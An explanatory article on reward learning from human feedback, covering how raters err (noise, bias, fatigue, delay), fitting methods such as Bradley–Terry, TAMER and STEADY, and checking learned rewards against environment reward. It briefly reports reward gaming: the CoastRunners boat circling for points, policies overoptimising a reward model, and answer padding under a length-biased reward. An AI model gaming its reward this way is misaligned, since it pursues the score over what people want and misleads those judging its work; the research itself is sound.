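# Learning from noisy or biased human feedback, and checking the learned reward against environment reward

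## Human feedback, reward models and environment reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) tries out actions and learns to favour the ones that earn a numerical reward. In a video game, the reward can be the score, and in a simulated robot task, a few lines of code can compute it from speed and position. For many tasks, such as scrambling an egg or giving a helpful answer, nobody knows how to write that code. People can still recognise good behaviour, so researchers ask them to score or compare what the agent does, fit a model to their judgements, and use the model's output as the reward.

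However, people sometimes press the wrong button or disagree with each other, and some reliably favour the wrong thing. A reward model can also match every judgement in its data and still reward bad behaviour in a situation that nobody judged. These problems raise the questions of how an agent can learn what people want from feedback with both random and systematic errors, and how anyone can tell whether the reward it learned is right.

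The first step in learning from human feedback is to measure how people err. The second is to decide what their feedback means, since a person who gives a "+1" could be judging one move or the whole performance. It makes sense to design learning methods that tolerate the errors only after these two steps. The last step is to check the learned reward against one known to be right, or against the best substitute if none exists.

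### A robot and a charger

A small robot stands in a corridor, three steps from its charger. Its *state* is the square it stands on, and its *actions* are a step left or a step right. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "always step toward the charger".

Suppose the task gives a reward of 10 for the step that reaches the charger and −1 for every other step. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over one attempt, or *episode*. Designers often make later rewards count for less with a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward that arrives after $t$ steps by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the direct three-step walk has a return of $-1 - 0.9 + 0.81 \times 10 = 6.2$. A robot that first steps away from the charger and then turns round needs five steps, and its return is about 3.1. The difference, also about 3.1, is the *regret* of the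 slower policy, meaning the return lost by using it instead of the better one.

Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form. A policy $\pi$ has the expected return

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$ and $R$ is the reward function. The formula takes an expected value because chance can enter at any step (a wheel may slip). The environment fixes the states, the actions and what each action leads to. It does not fix $R$, which somebody has to craft. A recorded sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory*, and most human feedback concerns a short clip of one.

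The same terms apply to language models. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the prompt as the state and the response as the action, so the policy is a probability distribution over responses. Many methods treat each prompt as a separate one-step task, so the return is the reward for one response, with no discounting. In this setting, the approach is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it was central to OpenAI's InstructGPT.

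### The loop

A person could in principle sit beside the agent and supply every reward by hand. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ruled this out on cost, because the learning systems they had in mind need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Their alternative was a loop of three processes that run side by side:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the reward that the current reward model predicts.
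2. A person sees two clips of the resulting behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. The person can also call them equal or decline to compare them.
3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to all the choices collected so far.

The reward model can score behaviour that no person has looked at, which reduces the amount of human feedback needed. Christiano and colleagues needed feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. In the corridor, the robot's owner might watch clips of the direct walk and the dawdling one, and pick the direct one. After enough such choices, the model should assign higher reward to steps toward the charger, including steps from squares that never appeared in a clip. The robot trains on those rewards, and the owner then judges its new behaviour.

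Some researchers run the loop only once, on a fixed batch of labelled recordings. This *offline* version is simpler, but as the policy improves, it reaches situations unlike anything in the batch, where the reward model's predictions are unreliable. A policy trained heavily on those predictions can get worse by the true standard while its predicted reward keeps rising, a failure called overoptimisation. For language models, Liu and colleagues report that developers usually start from a model already trained to imitate good human answers, and subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy drifts far from that model.

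### From judgements to numbers

Human feedback mostly comes in two forms. *Human scalar feedback* is a number that a person gives to a behaviour, such as −1, +1 or a mark out of ten. A *preference label* records which of two behaviours the person thought was better. Each form has its own standard method for fitting the reward model, written $\hat r$ in this literature.

For scores the recipe is squared error. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, use it for ratings from 1 to 10. If $v(\tau)$ is the rating of clip $\tau$ and there are $n$ rated clips, the fitting procedure minimises

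$$L(\hat r) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{\tau} \Big( v(\tau) - \sum_{s \in \tau} \hat r(s) \Big)^2 .$$

If the owner gives a walk a score of 7 and the model's rewards along it add up to 5, that walk adds $(7-5)^2 = 4$ to the sum of squared errors. Training adjusts the model's rewards to reduce that sum.

A person who scores an agent live, by pressing a button while watching, is reacting to something that has already happened. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) therefore multiplies each squared error by a weight for how likely the score was to refer to that particular action. In the paper's experiments, only actions from between 4 and 0.2 seconds before the button press count. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted score and does not add up future rewards, which is only one way to interpret the trainer's score.

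For preference labels nearly everyone starts from the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. Write $\hat R(\tau)$ for the total of the model's rewards over clip $\tau$. The probability that a person prefers $\tau^1$ to $\tau^2$ is then

$$P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) = \frac{e^{\hat R(\tau^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\tau^1)} + e^{\hat R(\tau^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(\tau^1) - \hat R(\tau^2))}} .$$

With totals of 2 and 1, the person should pick the first clip about 73% of the time. With totals of 6 and 1 the figure is over 99%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players gives the chance that one beats the other. To fit the model, one minimises the cross-entropy loss

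$$L(\hat r) = -\sum \big[\, \mu_1 \log P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) + \mu_2 \log P(\tau^2 \succ \tau^1) \,\big],$$

where the sum runs over the labelled pairs. Here $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 0$ if the person chose the first clip, the reverse if they chose the second, and both are ½ for a tie. In the 73% case, a vote for the first clip costs the model 0.31 and a vote for the second costs it 1.31, so surprising labels pull harder on the fit.

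The formula uses only the difference between the totals, so adding 100 to both changes nothing, and comparisons can never determine where zero lies. The labels have the same limitation, because a person shown two bad clips can call them equal but can't say that both are bad. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) take this as a reason to collect ratings instead, and they cite an earlier study in which people found rating less effortful than comparing. Christiano and colleagues' raters, however, found it much easier to be consistent in comparisons than in absolute scores.

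The Bradley–Terry formula also models human error, with wrong answers common when two clips are nearly equal and very rare when one is far better. Christiano and colleagues doubted that errors become so rare, since a tired rater can misjudge an easy pair too. They therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95%. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, also regard the formula as limiting. When a language model supplies the labels, they drop the randomness and assume that the labeller always picks the clip with the higher total reward.

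### Noise and bias

*Noise* means random errors unrelated to what the agent did. Suppose the robot's owner knows which walk was better, but their thumb slips on one label in ten. If they label the same pair a hundred times, about ninety labels will be right, and collecting more will make the correct answer clearer. Bradley–Terry errors don't fit this definition perfectly, because they are more common when the two options are close. But they are not biased toward any kind of behaviour, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe them as a structured type of noise.

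*Bias* means errors that depend systematically on the behaviour, the rater or the time. For example, a rater who takes length as a sign of quality will prefer a language model's long wrong answer to its short correct one, and will do so every time. A reward model trained on these labels learns to give longer answers higher reward, and more of these labels strengthen that association. A policy trained on that reward model will pad its answers.

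Noise is also easier to detect than bias. Asking the same person the same question twice exposes noise, because the answers vary, but it doesn't reveal a bias that is the same both times. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that bias is hard to measure when human feedback is the only source of reward. Measuring it requires comparing the feedback with something external, such as a set of examples with trusted labels or a reward function known in advance.

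### Three things that go by the name of reward

The literature uses "reward" and "true reward" loosely, which causes confusion, so this section distinguishes three terms. The *true objective* is what the people concerned want. *Environment reward* is the reward built into a task, such as a game score. The *reward model* is the function fitted to human feedback. For the corridor robot, the true objective might be a full battery and no collisions with the cat. The environment reward is 10 for arrival and −1 per step, with no penalty for hitting the cat. The reward model is whatever function training produced from the owner's labels.

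Environment reward can differ greatly from the true objective. A well-known example is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). According to DeepMind (2020), the goal was to finish the race as quickly as possible, but the agent also got reward for hitting green blocks along the track, and the best policy under that reward was to go round in circles hitting the same blocks. The agent had learned its reward correctly, but the people who chose the reward had specified the wrong objective.

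Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that a hand-written reward function is only an observation about what its designer wants, made with certain training situations in mind. Environment reward is therefore closer to human feedback than the phrase "ground truth" suggests, since both are evidence about the true objective. Metz and colleagues note that there may be no underlying reward function where the standard is taste and people's judgements are inconsistent.

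### Hiding the answer

The standard test of a reward-learning method uses a game or simulated robot that comes with an environment reward. Researchers hide that reward from the agent and train it on human feedback alone. They then score the trained agent with the hidden reward and compare its score with that of an agent that had the environment reward throughout training. Christiano and colleagues, who ran this test on Atari games and simulated robots, reason that if a person always prefers the clip with the higher total under some reward function, an agent that learns from those preferences should also score well under that function.

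Many simulated robot tasks end the episode when the robot falls over, so an agent can learn that falling matters even when the reward is hidden and there are no human labels. Christiano and colleagues therefore removed these early endings.

In a recent example of the whole procedure, Kharyal and colleagues had eight participants rate recorded clips of two simulated robots, 100 clips per robot. Participants chose their own rating scales, which had from 4 to 12 grades. The researchers fitted five reward models to each participant's ratings, trained a separate agent on each model, and scored the agents by environment reward, which was not used in training. On both robots, agents trained with their fitting method learned faster and reached a higher final return than agents trained with an older rating-based method. Environment reward can also show when an agent outperforms the people who trained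 it. Warnell and colleagues used 15 minutes of human feedback to train agents for the Atari game Bowling, and many of the agents scored higher than their trainers.

In many experiments, a program replaces the human raters and computes the labels from the hidden reward, sometimes adding random errors, so researchers can repeat an experiment thousands of times. Random errors are easy to simulate this way, but the biases of real raters are much harder because researchers must first know what those biases are. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of work on learning from preferences between 2012 and 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms with people other than themselves.

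Environment reward is a convenient reference because it is easy to compute and always scores the same behaviour the same way, but it can reward the wrong behaviour. If people had compared clips of the racing boat, they would presumably have preferred the ones in which it headed for the finish, and a reward model that matched their preferences perfectly would have done badly when checked against the game score. Milder versions of this problem occur in ordinary experiments. Kharyal and colleagues' participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar environment returns. Some of that difference may be error, and some may be a sensible preference that the environment reward does not express, but it is impossible to tell which from the returns alone. Christiano and colleagues dropped the penalties for large joint torques from their robot tasks because a person watching a video cannot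 see torque.

A high score is also ambiguous, because a reward model can differ from the environment reward and still produce a policy that scores higher on that reward than one trained on it directly. In the driving game Enduro, agents trained on human labels outscored a comparable agent trained on the game's own reward, apparently because people gave credit for any progress toward passing other cars. Yu and colleagues point out that the score also depends on the learning algorithm and on chance events in the environment, so a low score does not always mean the reward model is poor.

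The tasks that most need human feedback have no environment reward to check the learned reward against. When Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips, they could judge the result only by watching it. Good results on games with hidden scores show that a method can recover a reward when one exists. Using the method to train a language model also assumes that people make roughly the same kinds of error when judging answers as when judging clips of a robot.

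## Measuring the errors in human feedback

A designer can learn a lot about raters' mistakes before training anything, using only recorded clips and a plan for who rates which clip and how often. In a *repeat check*, the same rater sees the same clip twice. In an *overlap check*, several raters see the same clip. In a *reference check*, the designer compares the ratings with each clip's environment return, which the designer already knows.

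### Repeat checks

The second showing should come long enough after the first that the rater doesn't recognise the clip. *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines test–retest consistency as the share of repeated answers that stay the same. Getting from there to an error rate takes an assumption. Suppose a rater labels clips good or bad and gets each label wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently each time. The two labels for a clip agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

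$$P(\text{agree}) = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2 .$$

The robot's owner, whose thumb slips on one label in ten, would repeat 82% of their labels if they labeled the same clips again. The formula assumes that every clip is equally hard. Under that assumption, a rater who repeats 75% of their labels gets about 15% of them wrong. A rater who knows the right label for half the clips and guesses at random on the rest also repeats 75%, but gets 25% wrong.

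People change their answers most on close calls. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons within and across sessions. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers, then compared them again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Where they had first called one answer only "slightly better", they preferred it again in 17 of 29 comparisons, not far from chance. The Bradley–Terry formula roughly predicts this pattern.

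A changed answer can reflect a new view rather than a mistake. Some of Keswani and colleagues' participants seem to have simplified their rule over time and weighed fewer facts about the patients, while others changed in ways that looked random. The reward model should presumably reflect changes that come from further thought and ignore those that come from tiredness, but researchers can't tell the two apart from the choices alone.

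Annotators sometimes have no preference to measure. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found an annotator who scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. They examined 44 cases in which one person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 25 involved content on which nobody would have a stable opinion, and that in another 14 the annotator could reasonably have seen the answer in two ways. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model, which can come across as balanced or as evasive.

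Inconsistency can also accompany bias. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. It is not yet known whether such filtering produces better reward models.

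Repeating a question to check for consistent answers doesn't reveal whether someone misunderstood it. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, a person who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" may answer perfectly consistently even though the designer meant something else.

### Overlap checks

An overlap check can bring out that misreading, provided other raters read the word differently. Raw agreement between raters is misleading, however, because some of it comes from chance. Two people who call 70% of clips good, entirely at random, will agree on 58% of them. Researchers therefore use coefficients that subtract chance agreement. One of the simplest is Randolph's kappa,

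$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - 1/k}{1 - 1/k},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $k$ is the number of possible labels. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that random picking among the $k$ labels would give. Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job for rating scales and treats a near miss as less serious than a large gap.

Individual raters can be consistent and still disagree with each other. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a study in which annotators rated the similarity of two language-model answers on a five-point scale. Every repeated rating fell within one point of the original, but Krippendorff's alpha between annotators was only 0.37 for overall similarity, compared with 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Most likely, each annotator had a fairly stable standard that differed from the others'.

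Part of the difference between raters is plain severity. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied the people who review recordings of an AI agent that conducts job interviews. They treat each score as a sum,

$$\text{score} = \text{agent's quality at the time} + \text{reviewer's severity} + \text{random error}.$$

When two reviewers score interview recordings from the same fortnight, they are judging an agent of the same quality, so the gap between their average scores estimates how much stricter one is than the other. For the two main reviewers, the gap was 0.79 standard deviations. The fortnight of the interview explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, and adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%. The stricter reviewer joined partway through, so the raw average looked flat over the whole period, although scores corrected for severity showed the agent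 improving by about 0.1 standard deviations a month. If the reviewers had never worked on the same batches, it would have been impossible to tell whether lower scores came from a stricter reviewer or a worse agent.

The gap between reviewers also depended on the question. It was 1.40 standard deviations for latency, where reviewers had to decide how long a pause is too long, and close to zero for whether the video froze. The reviewer who was stricter on the graded items was more lenient in flagging critical failures, so subtracting a constant from each reviewer's scores would not have corrected them.

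The kind of disagreement matters as well as the amount, because a reward model can tolerate cases where one group sees a tie and the other has a preference much more easily than cases where their preferences are opposite. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) describes a test in which a trained internal group and a second group of annotators each compared 209 pairs of answers. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. In the remaining quarter, one group saw a tie where the other had a preference.

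If all the raters make the same error, they agree, so an overlap check won't detect it. Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that if both reviewers had relaxed their standards together, the result would have looked exactly like an improving agent. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that shared errors could arise when raters work under the same stressful conditions and all start to favour the same kind of answer. They present a plan for testing this hypothesis, but no evidence yet that the effect occurs.

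### Reference checks

The designer can find an error that everyone shares by using clips where the better one is already known. In the corridor, the direct walk has a return of 6.2 and the dawdling walk has a return of 3.1. If most raters prefer the dawdling walk, perhaps because the robot looks more careful, comparing their preferences with the returns will reveal the error. Asking the same raters again or adding more raters will not.

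For good-or-bad labels, *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the average distance from a reference label,

$$\text{bias deviation} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |F_i - G_i|,$$

where $F_i$ is the rater's label for item $i$ and $G_i$ is the reference label, both 0 or 1. The name is a little misleading, because random slips raise this number as much as bias does. To find bias, one has to sort the errors by type of behaviour and see whether they pile up somewhere, for instance on slow clips. For numerical scores it makes more sense to compare rankings, since nobody told the raters what one unit of environment reward is worth.

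Language tasks usually have no environment return, so human feedback has to be checked against expert labels or planted items with an obvious answer, such as a pair of identical responses. Expert labels also contain errors. *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, 2023) cites a study whose researchers agreed with hired labellers on 38% of items in one language task and 46% in another. On a small subset, the researchers agreed with each other only 60% of the time.

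Environment reward can be wrong too, so a mismatch is a reason to review the clip before attributing the error to the rater. A reference check also covers only the behaviour in the reference set. Kaufmann and colleagues mention a robot task in which labellers couldn't judge depth from flat video, so the learned reward didn't capture the intended behaviour. A reference set would have caught this only if it contained clips in which depth mattered.

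### How people use a reward button

Live scoring adds its own errors. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake in a video-game kitchen. Participants could use the mouse at any time to send a score between −1 and 1, and could click on an object to show that the score was about it. The instructions described all these messages as feedback.

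On average, 69.8% of the scores were positive. Most participants already favoured positive scores in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, so the imbalance wasn't just praise for her improvement. Several said in interviews that they thought she would learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues also suspected that negative scores seemed pointless to people because Sophie didn't visibly react to them. They did not test either explanation in this experiment.

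Many participants used scores to tell Sophie what to do next. Eight participants gave fewer than half of their object scores to the object she had just used. To find scores that could only be guidance, Thomaz and colleagues looked at positive scores for an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. Fifteen of the 18 participants gave such scores. Sophie's learning algorithm treated every score as feedback on what had already happened. In the corridor, if the robot steps the wrong way and its owner then presses "+1" to encourage it toward the charger, such an algorithm would reward the wrong step.

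*Delay* can produce the same mistake even when the person is only reacting to the past. If the robot takes a step every second and its owner needs a second and a half to react, the score arrives after the robot has taken another step. Deep TAMER's window of 0.2 to 4 seconds is an assumption about how long people take to react. A designer can check it for a particular group of raters by inserting an unmistakable event into a recording and timing the button presses that follow. Slow labelling is a separate problem. Kaufmann and colleagues note that people can take from seconds to minutes to answer a query, and that training on one of Christiano and colleagues' tasks was disrupted when a labeller departed from the usual schedule.

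*Fatigue* had not been measured in reinforcement learning, as far as Kaufmann and colleagues knew, so the better evidence comes from text labelling. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana. Their agreement (kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the students also increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which suggests that they were paying less attention.

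Fatigue may explain only part of the disagreement. Agreement depended on how close together in time the students labelled a tweet, but not on how fast they worked or how long the tweet was. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within one minute and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues point to coursework deadlines, which spread the later batches over many days. Students who worked at the same time may also have influenced each other, even though they could not see each other's labels in the software. With three people and one fixed order of batches, the data can't separate these explanations.

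*Shifting standards* can affect even alert raters. Sophie's trainers gave scores more often as training went on, apparently because they realised the scores were working. They averaged 0.77 scores per action, and some were giving more than one per action by the third quarter of training. A learner therefore gets less feedback early on, when it would help more. The standard for a good score can also change. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) reports that people who watched an agent learn scored similar behaviour inconsistently over time, which may be because they reward effort at first and expect results later. When feedback depends on the agent's current policy, a repeat check on old recordings can underestimate the change.

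### Ninety crowdworkers and a robot arm

Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, combined repeated clips, several raters and a known reward in one experiment. Each of 90 crowdworkers watched 200 three-second clips, each showing one movement of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half the workers clicked "good" or "bad" (binary feedback), and the other half picked a number from 0 to 10 (scalar feedback). The last 100 clips were identical to the first 100, but the workers didn't know this, and three robot experts who tried the study beforehand hadn't noticed.

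Workers who gave binary feedback gave the same answer both times on 76.3% of the clips. Workers who rated clips on an eleven-point scale matched exactly on only 25.2%, but 58.2% of their answers were within one point of the original and 77.7% were within two, about the same as the binary match rate. The two-point tolerance is no easier to meet by chance than a binary match, because random ratings would fall within two points about 40% of the time, while random binary answers would match 50% of the time. By the formula given earlier, the binary workers mislabelled about 14% of clips if their errors were evenly spread, and up to 24% if they were guessing on the hard ones. The task was easy, since the arm only had to reach a button.

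Some of the inconsistency came from workers' scoring drifting over time. For 74 of the 90 workers, the average score moved noticeably between the first hundred clips and the second, more often up than down. The change in a worker's overall pattern of scores was statistically significant for 15 of the 45 binary workers and 27 of the 45 scalar ones. A typical binary worker's pattern also differed significantly from those of 58% of the other binary workers, and a typical scalar worker's from those of 84% of the other scalar workers. These tests compare how workers spread their answers over the scale, so two workers who rank the clips identically can still differ significantly if one scores more harshly.

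Yu and colleagues then asked which form of feedback was closer to what learning algorithms need. The answer depends on the algorithm, because different algorithms treat a score as an estimate of different quantities. All of these start from the *Q-value*, written $Q(s,a)$, which is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. Take the robot three steps from its charger, where a step toward it has a Q-value of 6.2 and a step away has 3.1:

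- TAMER, the predecessor of Deep TAMER, needs the Q-value as a share of the total over all actions, according to Yu and colleagues. That gives 0.67 for the step toward the charger and 0.33 for the step away.
- COACH, another method for learning from live scores, needs the *advantage*, which is the Q-value minus the expected return of the current policy from that state. If the policy already walks straight to the charger, the advantages are 0 and −3.1.
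- Policy shaping needs only the ranking of the actions.

The researchers computed the rank correlation of each worker's feedback with all three quantities and found no significant difference between binary and scalar feedback on any of them. This is evidence against the common view that scalar feedback is too noisy to use, though it doesn't prove that the two are equally good.

Their remedy for the noise is a filter called STEADY, which sorts each person's scores into a positive pile and a negative pile:

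1. For the first 20 scores, anything above the average goes into the positive pile and the rest into the negative one.
2. STEADY tries each new score in both piles and keeps it where it leaves the piles further apart. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance that scores would have to move to turn one pile into the other.
3. The score then gets a weight. A score on the far side of its pile's average, away from the other pile, counts for more than one that lies between the piles.
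4. If a score could plausibly belong to either pile, the lowest positive score and the highest negative score change places, which reduces the overlap.

The learner receives the weight with a plus or minus sign. A 6 can therefore count as criticism from a person who rarely scores below 5.

To test the filter, Yu and colleagues trained a separate TAMER agent on each worker's feedback, ran each agent ten times on the real robot, and scored it by environment reward, with possible returns from −50 to 14. Agents trained on scalar feedback with STEADY scored 4.22 points higher on average than agents trained on binary feedback, and 5.12 higher than agents trained on the raw numbers minus 5. They also outscored agents trained with two simpler ways of converting numbers into good and bad. The result is encouraging, though it comes from one simple task, and different people gave the binary and scalar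 feedback. STEADY corrects for how a person uses the scale but can't correct a preference for the wrong movement, because that person's scores would also separate clearly into two groups.

### Suspect labels in public preference data

Anyone who downloads a preference dataset usually can't run these checks, because the raters are gone and few items appear twice. A program can still look for labels that seem out of place. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, did this for five datasets with Cleanlab, an open-source tool:

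| Dataset | Labelled by | Labels | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language model | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |

Cleanlab uses a method called confident learning, which Northcutt and colleagues published in 2021. It works as follows:

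1. Split the data into parts. Train a classifier on all the parts but one, use it to predict the labels in the part left out, and repeat until every example has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
2. For each label, average the probability that the model gives to it over all the examples that carry it. This average is the label's threshold.
3. Count an example as a probable error if the model's probability for a *different* label reaches that label's threshold.
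4. Use the counts to estimate how many labels of each kind are wrong, and flag about that many, starting with the examples where the model most strongly favours the other label.

Suppose the model gives answers labelled bad an average probability of 0.7 of being bad. If it gives an answer labelled good a probability of 0.75 of being bad, that label is probably wrong. A probability of 0.6 isn't high enough to count the label as a probable error, even though the model leans toward "bad", because it is usually more confident than that about answers labelled bad.

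A flag therefore means that a model confidently disagrees with a label. The model may be wrong, or people may reasonably differ on the question. In the tweets Abdulmumin and colleagues studied, by far the most common disagreement was between "negative" and "neutral", often because political comments in Setswana express criticism indirectly. A classifier could learn the majority's reading and flag the minority's labels even though they aren't mistakes.

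The two highest figures in the table deserve particular suspicion. If 48% of a balanced set of good-or-bad labels were wrong, the labels would be barely better than coin tosses. SHP and HH-RLHF record which of two answers people preferred, while Pan and colleagues work with labels for single answers. Converting preferences into such labels marks the better of two bad answers as good and the worse of two excellent answers as bad. A model that sees one answer at a time will often assign a different label even if the person chose correctly. HelpSteer's annotators gave each answer a helpfulness score from 0 to 4, which suits this analysis much better. The difference in format probably explains a good part of the gap between 4% and 48%.

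A low share of flagged labels doesn't prove that the labels are good either. If annotators always favour long answers, the classifier learns the same preference and doesn't flag it. To check the flags, researchers can give a sample of flagged and unflagged items to new raters who don't know which is which. If the new raters nearly always agree with the classifier on the flagged items, either most of the original labels are wrong or the raters share the classifier's bias. If they disagree with each other, the right label is probably a matter of opinion.

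### Retrain the raters, change the scale or model the error

Retraining makes sense when raters contradict themselves on easy clips or have misunderstood the task, but its effect may not last. Abdulmumin and colleagues' students practised on 65 tweets and discussed their disagreements before they started. Their agreement was excellent for the first few batches and then declined, so it is worth mixing a few repeated and reference clips into every batch. If raters are consistent with themselves but not with each other, the designer should ask them how they interpret the question. Better instructions can help if their interpretations differ, but if they agree on the meaning and want different things, training them to agree would only hide the difference.

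When errors come from how the question is asked, it is better to change the scale or the interface. If raters don't repeat their exact scores but do stay within two points, fine distinctions on the scale carry little information, and a coarser scale or a filter such as STEADY is reasonable. If raters don't repeat their slight preferences, they need a way to report a tie. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests its models only on the pairs that people had judged "much better". Zhang and Esposito's results favour questions about events ("did the robot touch the wall?") over questions of degree ("was it too close?"). Thomaz and colleagues planned a second mouse button for guidance, so that people could direct Sophie's attention without rewarding her.

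Some errors will remain, and the learning method has to allow for them. Random errors are the easiest to allow for, because a repeat check measures their rate. Using a rate from a different task is risky. Yu and colleagues' workers made errors on perhaps 14–24% of clips, well above the 5% that Christiano and colleagues' assumption implies for the easiest pairs. A measured rate also makes the noise in simulated raters more realistic. Differences in severity need a correction for each rater, and probably for each type of question. A bias that all the raters share is the hardest to model, because the size and direction of the correction have to come from reference clips that include the behaviour the raters misjudge.

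## Deciding what a trainer's score means

Whether a score is a mistake depends on what the trainer meant by it. For example, a trainer might praise a robot for an action that is better than its usual behaviour but not the best one available. The praise is correct if it means that the robot is improving, but wrong if it means that the robot chose the best action. A learning algorithm has to use one interpretation, and the choice can lead to completely different behaviour from the same scores.

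For example, suppose the robot starts five steps from its charger. Its owner gives +1 for every step toward the charger and −0.5 for every step away, because they find praising easier than criticising. An algorithm that picks the highest-scoring action in each square sends the robot straight to the charger. An algorithm that adds up future scores, with a discount factor of 0.99, makes the robot step forward and back forever, because each round trip earns another half point.

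Researchers have interpreted a trainer's score in four main ways. It can be a judgement that already takes an action's long-term effects into account, an ordinary reward for the agent to add up, a comparison with the agent's current behaviour, or a rank.

### A judgement that already includes the future: TAMER

A trainer who watches the robot step toward the charger knows where the step leads. Knox and Stone (2008) designed *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) for scores that already reflect this knowledge. The agent learns to predict the trainer's score for each action and takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't look ahead, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. In Tetris, the agent cleared an average of more than 50 lines by its third game and learned about ten times faster than the best agents without a trainer.

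Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, write out the method for a simple reward model, $\hat r(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$. Here $\phi(s,a)$ is a list of numbers that describe the situation and the action, and $w$ is a list of adjustable weights. The agent repeats four steps:

1. **Credit.** A button press always comes late, so the agent divides the score among recent actions. Let $f$ be the probability density of the person's delay. An action that took place between $a$ and $b$ seconds before the press gets the share $c = \int_a^b f(x)\,dx$.
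2. **Label.** The action's label $h$ is the sum, over all presses, of the score times the action's share of it.
3. **Update.** The prediction error is $\delta = h - \hat r(s,a)$, and the weights change by $w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\delta\,\phi(s,a)$, where $\alpha$ is a small learning rate.
4. **Choice.** The agent takes the action $a$ with the highest $\hat r(s,a)$.

Suppose the owner's delay is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, and the robot takes a step every 0.3 seconds. The owner presses +1 when the current step is 0.1 seconds old. The current step gets no credit, and the three steps before it, starting with the most recent, get 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. If the model had predicted 0.2 for the step that got 1/2, and $\alpha$ is 0.2, its prediction rises to 0.26 (assuming one weight covers exactly this square and action). Several quick presses add up, so people can praise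 more strongly by pressing faster.

Designers also have to decide how the agent should treat steps where the trainer gives no score. Li and colleagues' agent stopped learning at those steps until the trainer's next press. In the grid-world experiments in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014), the agent updated its model at every step, so a missing score counted as 0. If the trainer stops pressing once the agent does well, counting missing scores as 0 gradually pulls the predicted scores for good actions back toward zero.

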